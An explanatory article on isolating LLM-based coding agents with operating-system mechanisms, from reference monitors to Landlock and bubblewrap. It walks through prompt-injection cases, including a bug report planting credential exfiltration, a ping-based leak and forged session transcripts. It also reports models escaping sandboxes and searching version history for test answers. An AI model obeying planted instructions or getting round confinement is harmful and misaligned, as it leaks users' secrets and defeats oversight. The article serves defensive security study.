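# System-level isolation of LLM-based agents

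## What is an LLM agent allowed to do on an ordinary computer?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adapt this definition from the programmer Simon Willison. The tools are ordinary pieces of software that, for example, run commands, search the web or write to a calendar. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run on developers' own machines, where they edit source files, run tests and fetch web pages.

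Isolating an agent means limiting what it can do to a machine and its data, using mechanisms that work regardless of what text the model produces. Most of the vocabulary comes from operating systems, which have kept programs and users apart for more than fifty years. But much of that work protects users from one another, and an agent runs as its user, with that user's permissions.

### From a request to a command

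Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens when a user types a request, such as adding a diagram to a project's README file. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, adds the request to the end of a prompt that already contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the current directory. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for an action. One of Bolin's examples names the tool "shell" and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and a directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of calls.

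Pirch and colleagues write nearly the same procedure as pseudocode. The harness keeps a list of messages *M*, which starts with the system prompt *p*ₛ and the user's prompt *p*ᵤ. At each step, it computes *x* = LLM(*M*) and appends *x* to *M*. If *x* is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result as well. The model therefore produces only text and can affect the machine only through the harness.

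*M* is a single list containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page content returned by a tool, and the next output depends on all of them. Codex labels each item with a role, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The label indicates how much weight an item should have, but no software outside the model enforces the ranking.

### What the kernel checks

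When the harness runs `cat README.md`, the operating system handles the command. A running program is a process, and a process cannot read the disk directly. *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) explains that if it could, any program could read or write the entire disk, and file permissions would have no effect. The processor therefore has two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the hardware blocks operations such as direct disk access. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, where it can perform any operation.

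A process that needs a file makes a system call, and printing a README takes a few such calls. For each one, the process puts the number of the service it needs in an agreed place and executes a trap instruction, which raises the privilege level and jumps into the kernel at an entry point that the kernel set when the machine started. The kernel examines the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the program in user mode.

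Whether the kernel refuses a request depends on who owns the process. *Access Control*, Reiher's chapter in the same textbook, describes what happens when a process asks to open a file. The kernel looks up the process's owner, finds the file's list of permissions, and checks whether the list grants that owner the requested kind of access. On Unix-like systems the list is usually nine bits, which specify whether the file's owner, a group and everyone else can read, write or execute the file. The decision is based on the account, the file and the kind of access, not on the purpose of the request.

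Each Linux process has numeric user IDs, and any process it starts receives copies of them (Linux manual pages, *credentials(7)*). Some specially marked programs switch to a different user ID when they start, but test runners and coding agents normally do not. If a developer opens a terminal, its shell starts the harness, and the harness starts another shell that runs `cat`, all of these processes have the developer's ID. The kernel therefore treats a file request from `cat` exactly as it would treat one from the terminal.

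An LLM agent on an ordinary computer can usually access whatever the user who started it can. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program holds because of who started it and doesn't have to name when it acts. A text editor that needs one file can open every file its user can. An agent has the same access, including to saved passwords, cloud keys and private documents, and it can usually open outgoing network connections too, because an ordinary process needs no special permission for them. The agent's process still runs in user mode, and the kernel still blocks it from other people's files. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the agent's privileges, if taken literally, when it describes the agent as running in effect at "ring 0", the processor's most privileged level. But on a laptop with one user, nearly everything worth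 stealing belongs to that user, so the agent can reach it.

People have mostly accepted this for conventional programs. A compiler may contain bugs or even malicious code, but it follows instructions that somebody wrote beforehand and that others can inspect. An agent's next command, however, depends on text that has only just entered its prompt, some of it from strangers.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

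Ambient authority conflicts with least privilege, one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits damage, since a program can misuse only the rights it has. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused any given right.

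Two of their other principles apply to writing such limits. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what to permit. A mistake in that list tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through that nobody may notice. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

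Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because nobody can say before the work begins what access will be necessary. An agent that has to fix a test needs the project's files and a way to run the tests, but it may also turn out to need a library from the internet or a server's log. Broad access is also much of what makes an agent useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that coding agents are of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network. Much of the engineering is an attempt to reconcile least privilege with this need for broad access, with acceptable trade-offs.

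A rule about privileges also needs something to enforce it, and here the standard account is older still. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that one of these people would be malicious and would hold a legitimate account. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of authorised references. Anderson set three criteria:

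1. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the mechanism can switch it off.
2. It must always run. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same criteria.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

According to Anderson, no commercial system of the time met all three criteria for a reference monitor. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user. This violated the second criterion, that the monitor check every access. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor violated the third, that the monitor be small enough to verify, because the operating system contained between 200,000 and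 300,000 instructions.

The trusted computing base is a wider notion, covering all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on a component. For file permissions on a Linux laptop, the base includes the processor, the kernel and the programs that run with administrator rights. If the guarantee is that an agent will not send out a cloud key, and only a sentence in the prompt forbids this, then the base includes the model, which nobody can analyse completely. Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance takes effect only through the model, so later text can override it. Li and colleagues find that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's criteria.

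### The confused deputy

Even when a reference monitor works perfectly, a program with legitimate rights can do the wrong thing by using them on somebody else's behalf. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, where it stored the statistics in a file called STAT. The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the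 debugging text replaced the billing records.

Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not check for BILL by name either, because SYSX contained other sensitive files. The code had been correct when its author wrote it, and it became wrong when staff added the licence. The compiler then had two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, a term still used for a program with legitimate rights that someone else tricks it into misusing.

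Hardy proposed replacing names with capabilities. An access-control list stays with a resource and lists the users who may use it, whereas a user or program holds a capability, an unforgeable reference (Saltzer and Schroeder call it a "ticket") that both names a resource and grants specified rights to it. If Tymshare's users had given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, the trick would have failed, because the user who named BILL had no capability for it.

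### Prompt injection and other causes of harm

An agent is also a deputy, and it is easier to confuse. Hardy's attacker could supply only the name of an output file, whereas an agent takes in free text from anyone whose writing its tools fetch. Prompt injection is text that someone places in an agent's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an indirect injection, because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

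The title compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which text from a web form runs as a command in the database language SQL. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as instruction and another as data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to resist, labeling untrusted passages or scanning for known attacks. But David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully prevented, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

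Anthropic separates three causes of harm. The user may misuse the agent, from malice or carelessness, for example by having it run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox (an execution environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach) to complete a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. An outsider may attack through prompt injection or conventional flaws in the software around the model.

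Limits on what an agent can reach work whether a harmful action stems from planted instructions, a user's mistake, or a bad shortcut by the model. If a key never enters the environment where the agent runs, the agent cannot leak it from there. A filter that looks for planted instructions does not address the other two causes.

### The bug report

Suppose a developer starts a coding agent in a project's directory on a laptop and asks it to fix a failing test. The access key to a cloud account is in a file elsewhere in the developer's home directory, where command-line tools for cloud services commonly store such keys. The harness runs the agent's tool calls without asking the developer and adds no sandbox.

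The model requests a run of the tests, and the output points to a function that returns the wrong date. A comment in the test links to a bug report on a public site where anyone can post, so the model requests the report too. A stranger has described the bug accurately, but has added a paragraph telling whoever works on it to first read the cloud key file and send its contents to an outside address, supposedly to help reproduce the bug. The harness appends the whole report to the prompt.

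Suppose the model's next output is a shell command that reads the key file and posts the contents to that address. The harness recognizes a well-formed tool call and starts a shell, which inherits the developer's user ID. The kernel lets the command open the key file because the developer owns the file and may read it. The kernel also allows the connection to the outside address because an ordinary user's process may make one. The command sends out the key even though every check worked as intended, and the agent can go on to repair the test.

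The only step that could have gone differently was the model's choice of output after the report entered the prompt. The model's judgement at that step does offer some protection. On a benchmark of injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7, one of its older models. After 100 adaptive attempts, the rate was around 5 to 6%, and a stranger can make many attempts through a public bug tracker.

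Models are much worse at judging which instructions to refuse when the instructions seem to come from the user. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. That rate does not apply to the bug report, which arrives through a tool and so gives a model more reason for suspicion, but the situation after a model complies is the same. Anthropic concluded that the only defences that hold in such a case are in the environment, namely a block on the outgoing request and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

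Some agent products add their own limits. Claude Code at launch let the model read files freely but asked the user before any write, shell command or network access, so the developer would at least have been asked before the key was sent out. Codex has a sandbox for its own shell tool, although Bolin notes that it does not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own guardrails. An ordinary Linux installation neither asks for such approval nor sandboxes a program that its user has chosen to run.

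## How does adding an agent change the security and complexity of an operating system?

Installing a coding agent gives a machine a second piece of software, besides the operating system, that starts processes, reads and writes files, opens network connections, loads extensions and keeps records between sessions. A language model chooses most of these actions. The kernel is unchanged, and user IDs, file permissions and the boundary between user mode and kernel mode work as before. Li and colleagues argue that the agent should be analysed as an operating system in its own right. They say agents took on the functions of an operating system within about three years, without most of the protections that operating systems acquired over five decades.

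An agent counts as an operating system for them if it meets three criteria:

1. It shares the host's processes, files, connections and memory among several activities, such as a main task, background jobs and sub-agents (further agents that it starts to do part of the work).
2. Those activities reach outside resources only through a fixed interface that the agent controls, namely the tool call.
3. It keeps state, such as notes, settings and schedules, that outlasts a session and shapes later ones.

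A chatbot meets none of the three criteria. A program that calls one tool and then retains nothing meets only the criterion about a fixed interface. Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex), Google's Gemini CLI, and the open platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT meet all three.

The fixed-interface criterion is too lenient because a shell started by a tool call makes system calls directly to the Linux kernel, and the harness receives only the output. An ordinary program cannot bypass the kernel in this way. Several of the weaknesses below result from this difference.

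Li and colleagues attribute the missing protections to a difference in assumptions. Operating-system designers assumed that a running program might be hostile, and they added each protection against a particular threat. Agent developers assumed that the model would cooperate, so they built the functions first and added protections late, often as advice in a prompt.

### A checklist from the textbooks

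To find out what is missing, Li and colleagues took their list of mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks rather than papers about agents, because a list based on known attacks on agents would leave out anything nobody had yet attacked. The list has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, including memory, files, networking, software packages and time. For each mechanism, they looked for a counterpart in the documentation and source code of the five products and in research published from 2022 to 2026. They left out the model and its context window (the text it can take in at once), which they treat as the machine's processor.

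| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Carried over essentially intact | Reading and writing files | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A path check in the file tool that a shell command avoids | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
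| Mutated | Present, but different enough that the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session restores its text and not its running state | 14 |

The counts for these four verdicts already add up to 116. Li and colleagues also call nine mechanisms "novel", meaning that the problem has no analogue in operating systems. In the full map, "novel" is a second label, and six of the nine also count as missing, two as mutated and one as degraded. The token quota, for example, is missing because no agent had one, and novel because tokens are a computing resource that is also money.

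Seven of the 11 intact mechanisms are plain functions. The other four are protections at the border between the agent and its host: hooks (code that runs before a tool call and can block it), separate address spaces, virtual machines and sandboxes. Inside that border, the map shows no privilege levels, quotas, transactions, package signing or trustworthy logs.

The figure of 65 counts entries in a list, not vulnerabilities. Five of the missing entries only refer back to another subsystem. Control groups, the Linux feature that limits how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use, are listed as missing under both isolation and resource accounting. The host may also offer a feature that is missing inside the agent. For example, an administrator can already put a control group around a whole agent.

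The evidence is also uneven. Experiments support 25 of the verdicts, and published measurements, attacks or documentation support ten, with three mechanisms in both groups. The remaining 84 rest on the researchers' own analysis of how the products work. "Missing" means that they found no counterpart, though one may exist.

### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms, mostly ones where documentation could not show whether software or only prompt text enforced a boundary. They ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers with no route to the internet, all connected to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. They judged each result by the container's state afterwards, because a tool's own report can be wrong. One tool printed "deleted" after the harness had refused the command.

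In scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed whether the harness would stop an action whatever a model did. In real-model runs, the model chose its own actions, and the researchers repeated each condition five times. With so few runs, even an event that happened every time may have a true rate of little more than half, because the lower end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval when all *n* runs agree is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), which is 0.57 for *n* = 5. The scripted runs are deterministic, so they do not have this uncertainty.

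One experiment tested whether three agents could write a file outside the project's directory. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write even in bypass mode, the setting that skips permission checks. The file tools of the other two agents did not check the path in that mode. A shell command in bypass mode wrote the file under all three. When the real model ran in Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Nothing suggests malice, since the model had a task and used a tool that worked when another failed.

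Li and colleagues conclude that checks sit in individual tools and not in the process. That is true of Gemini CLI's path check, but in its default and "edits" modes, Codex CLI relies on a kernel-enforced sandbox, which held in their experiment. Claude Code's approval prompt also held in those modes. The experiment therefore shows that a check inside one tool is weak, and that users who choose bypass mode give up the stronger checks.

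Network access followed a similar pattern. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address of an internal server, but a shell command reached the server under Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. When the real model chose the actions, Codex CLI's agent connected in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's connected in one, and Claude Code's never tried. All three used the same model, so the difference probably comes from each product's system prompts and tools, whose effects the study did not separate.

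A sub-agent has no fewer rights than the agent that started it. In 45 runs covering every product and mode, a sub-agent could write outside the project if and only if its parent could. Stopping a task can also fail. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.

The results on saved sessions are more worrying. When a user resumes a session, the harness reads the saved transcript back into the prompt. The researchers appended a forged record in the transcript's own format, and all three products loaded it as a message from the user in all 24 runs. They ignored a record in the wrong format in all 18 runs. Forging a record requires write access to the user's files, which a stranger on the internet lacks but the agent has. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Only a filter on a piece of shell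 syntax stopped Gemini CLI from doing the same. An attacker who succeeds once with a prompt injection could therefore plant an instruction that the harness later loads as a message from the user. The transcript is also the agent's log, so the attacker could change the record that an investigator would read.

A missing check did not always lead to harm. Only Claude Code's own write tool rejects an edit based on an outdated copy of a file, yet simultaneous edits by others survived in all 99 valid real-model runs because the model reread the file or appended to it. A false date in a note also changed nothing in 30 runs, because the model checked the system clock. However, the model accepted a false time in all 15 runs where a tool supplied one. When a check is missing, the user depends on the model's behavior, which may change with the next model.

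Of the 25 verdicts tested, 16 held as predicted, seven became more precise and two moved from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues add that if the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. This extrapolation is weak support because they picked the 25 for being testable and uncertain rather than at random.

### Why a rule in a prompt fails Anderson's criteria

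Li and colleagues also graded existing defences against Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor. For example, a system prompt might contain the rule "never read files outside this project".

A rule in the prompt can be bypassed because no code checks it before a file opens. If the model produces a tool call that breaks the rule, the harness carries it out. The rule is also open to tampering because later text in the same prompt can override it, and nobody can verify it because its effect depends on the model. A better-worded rule, or a model that follows rules more reliably, will fail less often, but the rule will still be open to bypass and tampering, and nobody will be able to verify it.

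Defences outside the model do better. Hooks, information-flow monitors and layers that restrict tool use all meet the audit's criteria on bypassing and tampering. Host sandboxes, formal policy enforcement and AgentSpec, a language for writing run-time constraints, meet those criteria and the one on verification.

These grades need two qualifications. First, the experiments show that an external check covers only the routes its designers thought of, so a hook on the file tool does not check shell commands. A monitor that is itself a model is also weaker because it reads text the agent controls. Second, "verifiable" in this audit means that somebody can check the policy in advance, which is less than Anderson asked for. A Linux sandbox passes because its rules are clear, even though it depends on the Linux kernel, which is far larger than the Honeywell system that Anderson considered too large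 to analyse.

### What plays the part of the kernel?

Pirch and colleagues also compare an agent to an operating system, but they assign the parts differently. They treat the model as an untrusted user and the agent's runtime, roughly the harness, as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the context window to memory, and skills to programs. A skill is an installable package of instructions that sometimes includes programs. Li and colleagues treat the whole agent apart from the model as the operating system, and the model as its processor.

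Where one looks for a security fault depends on whether one treats the runtime as the kernel or the model as the processor. A kernel is supposed to block improper requests from users, so if the runtime is the kernel, every harmful action that a manipulated model carries out is a defect in the runtime. A processor executes whatever instructions reach it and relies on privilege levels for protection. If the model is the processor, the fault is that the agent has no lower privilege level in which to handle untrusted text.

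*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a third answer, a security layer beneath agents. The ordinary kernel keeps control of memory, devices and low-level isolation, while the added layer decides, for example, which content may enter the model's context and which tool actions the host permits.

None of these analogies quite describes today's agents. The harness is an ordinary program in user mode, and the programs it starts can act without going through it. Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that in many agents the model, the tools and the file access all share one trust domain. Their analogy works better as a specification of what a runtime would have to do to count as a kernel.

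Pirch and colleagues then tested four runtimes against that specification. All four are assistants that run on the user's own system, take requests through messaging apps and accept third-party skills. OpenClaw is the original and the most popular. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation, Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. They left out coding agents because they considered their execution environments more tightly controlled. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that how tightly controlled these environments are depends a good deal on the mode the user selects.

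The 16 attacks came either from someone with access to the agent's messaging channel or from a malicious skill. Before each attack, the researchers restored a virtual machine to a clean snapshot. They then watched for the harmful event using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent.

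| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

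NemoClaw's container stopped four of the five attacks on the sandbox, including an attempt to read credentials from the user's home directory. But it stopped none of the five attacks on the separation of users, skills and memory, because all of these took place inside the container. In the simplest one, a user tells the agent a secret, and then a different user asks for it and gets it. That attack worked on all four agents, and so did asking the agent to message a third person who had never contacted it.

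These figures come from tests with a single open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122b. The choice of model matters more than the researchers' summary implies, which calls its effect negligible for a substantial part of the attacks. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from seven to six, but those on OpenClaw fell from 16 to five. Five may be too low, because the researchers adapted few of the attacks to the new models, to save money, and a simple injection was enough to overcome a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between IronClaw and OpenClaw still makes sense, because OpenClaw enforces very little itself and depends mostly on the model's refusals to stop attacks.

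### Where the added complexity comes from

On a machine without agents, only the kernel's rules about accounts and files determine whether a program may write a file. An agent adds a second set of rules, about tools, directories and modes, and nothing keeps the two sets consistent, so a write that fails in the file tool can succeed in the shell. The harness keeps its rules in settings files that belong to the user, so the kernel lets the agent edit them. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could edit these files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in its "edits" mode, but they did not test whether the altered settings took effect.

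Neither the kernel's rules nor the harness's rules describe what the user wants. The kernel handles requests to open files and connections, while the harness mostly works with the names and arguments of commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code that exploited this. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it let `ping` run without approval because `ping` normally just tests whether another machine responds. An injected instruction told the agent to read a secret and include it in the name of the machine to ping. Looking up that name sent the secret to the attacker's server. The attack broke neither the harness's rule about `ping` nor the kernel's rules about files and connections.

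Writing good access rules for an agent is hard because the right ones depend on the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a project's tracker. Under least privilege, the agent could visit that page and write in the comment box, but could not access anything else in the user's account. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose permission to write. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can declare its permissions once. With an agent, someone or something has to work out the permissions from each new request in English, possibly when the context already contains a stranger's text.

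An agent also uses text to make decisions that a kernel makes in code. A kernel picks the next process to run by a fixed policy and reports failures as numbered codes, whereas an agent's model picks the next step based on everything in its context, including the prose that a failed tool call returns. Anyone who can write an error message can therefore suggest what the agent should do next, which makes the system easier to attack. The system is also harder to test, because the same request can lead to different actions on different days.

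Extensions make the system even less predictable. Many agents load tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Each tool's description goes into the prompt, where it can act as an instruction, and the server's operator can change it after installation. Skills are also hard to predict. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and the model decides at run time which tools to call, so a reviewer can't determine what a skill will do by reading it. A malicious skill may also change the list of directories the system searches for programs, so that a trusted command name runs the attacker's program.

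Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with software that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers do this constantly and fairly safely, because a browser can identify the address each script came from, a site can specify which sources to allow, and sandboxes confine the scripts. In an agent, the origin of a sentence is hard to establish. The usual substitute for a sandbox is training the model to give some sources less weight, which works only some of the time. An agent also can't reject all new instructions, because it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool.

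Each added control becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, excludes the model from this base but includes a policy engine, code that validates capabilities, a mediation layer, sandbox controls, an audit system and state management, in addition to the kernel and the hardware. Keeping the model out is sensible, but the new components can have bugs. OpenClaw's security audit checks for calls to `eval`, a function that runs text as code, but misses them if the opening parenthesis is on the next line. By late April 2026, five months after its release, OpenClaw had over 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

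If a model makes the access decisions, it also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and observe that attackers can exploit the other 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers would probably do better, because they learn from failed attempts.

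### Is an agent just another untrusted process?

Operating systems have always run untrusted programs. One could therefore put the harness and all the processes it starts behind a boundary that the kernel enforces, and ignore everything inside the agent, including the 65 missing mechanisms. The trusted computing base would then hardly grow, because a guarantee that the kernel enforces alone does not depend on the harness.

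*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defends much of this view. It treats the model as an operating system treats a process, assuming nothing about how it behaves, and requires every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use. The security guarantee therefore still holds if the model is replaced.

Ke (2026), in *Quine*, built an agent on the same principle. Ke argues that agent frameworks imitate in application code what the kernel already does well, such as containing faults with exception handlers when separate address spaces would do it in hardware. In Quine, every agent is an ordinary Unix process. Its identity is its process number, it starts sub-agents as child processes, and it reports success or failure with a numeric exit status. Standard tools can limit its resources or kill it. The core takes about 3,100 lines of code. By using existing kernel features, this design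 supplies several things that Li and colleagues marked as missing or degraded, such as stable task identifiers and resource limits.

The test results support this view for the outer boundary. Codex CLI's kernel sandbox held where a check in a single tool failed. Only two of 15 sandbox attacks succeeded against the three agents that Pirch and colleagues ran with sandboxing. They also used the kernel to record what four very different agents did, which partly solves the problem of logs that an agent can rewrite. These records show which file a process opened, but not which document led the model to open it. A sandbox could also have hidden the developer's cloud key in the earlier bug report example.

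When an agent runs as a process, the kernel cannot enforce all the separation the agent needs. Quine gives an agent its mission as a command-line argument and its material through a separate input stream, so the kernel keeps the two apart. But the program then passes both to the model in a single context, labelled by role, and from there the separation depends on the model's training. Quine's processes also share the filesystem by default. Ke concludes that processes are a sound but incomplete basis for running agents, and proposes adding environments built for the particular task and actions that an agent can later revise.

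A process boundary also doesn't help when the task itself needs dangerous rights. Suppose the test passes and the developer asks the agent to deploy the fix to the cloud account. The agent now needs the key and a network connection, and the stranger's bug report is still in its context. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for code run by agents, uses the common name "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Confining one process cannot separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs them all. A stricter sandbox could allow connections only to the cloud provider, but planted text could still get the agent to delete a database there with the developer's key.

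*Sandlock* proposes splitting the task into separately confined stages so that no stage both reads untrusted content and has network access. In the example, one process would read the bug report and repair the code, and another would hold the key and deploy the repaired code. The kernel can enforce the limits on each process, but it cannot determine where to divide the task or whether the repaired code is safe to deploy.

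## How does a sandbox confine an agent?

A sandbox gives a process fewer rights than the user who started it. Linux and macOS can apply extra checks to one process and everything it starts, while a virtual machine gives the process a different kernel. These options differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can still reach. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in the code that implements any of them may let the program escape.

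### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the directory tree, the list of processes or the network. The kernel looks up each path or address in this private version, which may leave out most of the host, and intercepts nothing extra.

Bubblewrap is a small tool that sets this up for a single command. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts from an empty directory tree in memory, and the caller lists which host directories should appear there and whether each is read-only or writable. It can also create a network namespace with only a loopback device, so programs inside can connect to each other but not to the outside. The README that Debian distributes with Bubblewrap warns that the arguments alone determine the level of protection, so mounting the whole disk as writable leaves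 the files on it unprotected.

The confined program still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. Namespaces can expose more of that kernel to it, because a user who creates a user namespace (a private set of account numbers) has administrator-like rights inside it and can use kernel functions that are normally off limits. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block bubblewrap from creating user namespaces by default, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a security profile that lifts the block. *Sandlock* lists a rough start-up time of 30 ms for tools of this kind, for comparison.

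### Seccomp

Seccomp lets a process attach a filter, a small program that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it with an error code, kill the process or hand the decision to another process. Child processes inherit the filter.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter receives the system call's number and raw arguments but cannot follow a pointer. When a process opens a file, the argument is only the memory address where the path is stored. A filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot block access to a cloud key while allowing access to the project's source code. Filters are restricted in this way because another thread might replace the path after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it.

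The same documentation warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces how much kernel code a program can reach, but the program still shares everything behind the permitted calls with the rest of the machine.

### Landlock and Seatbelt

Landlock, which entered Linux in version 5.13, can distinguish between files. It lets a process without administrator rights give up some of its own access. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes the three steps with sample code. The process lists the kinds of action to restrict, adds rules that allow some of these actions in particular directories or on particular network ports, and applies the ruleset to itself. The kernel then refuses every listed action that no rule allows. Any process that the restricted process starts afterwards inherits the restriction, and none can remove it. This suits agents well, because the programs that a shell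 command starts are confined too.

Landlock, however, cannot yet restrict the calls that read a file's size and dates or change its permissions. A command that cannot open the developer's key file could still make it readable by other accounts on the machine. Seccomp could block permission changes, but only by blocking them inside the project too. A mount namespace solves the problem because the key file has no path inside it.

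Landlock can restrict network traffic by port but not by address, and it only recently added rules for UDP, the protocol that most name lookups use. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program applies whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. On an older kernel, such a program would leave UDP open, which could allow a secret to leak through a name lookup, as in the `ping` attack on Claude Code described earlier.

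Seatbelt is the macOS counterpart. The kernel checks each confined process against a policy, but the process still shares that kernel with the rest of the system. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but does not rank Seatbelt against them, because the ranking would depend on the threats considered. Anthropic uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, and describes the delay from both as low but gives no times.

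### A policy for the failing test

The developer from the earlier example wants the agent's commands to read and write the project, touch no other files and have no network. Taken literally, that policy would prevent any program from starting, because even `cat` needs its own executable file and some shared libraries. The policy therefore has to add read-only access to `/usr`. If the project is in `/home/dev/app`, a bubblewrap version for a typical Linux system looks like this:

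```
bwrap --unshare-all --new-session \
      --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/dev/app /home/dev/app \
      --chdir /home/dev/app \
      pytest
```

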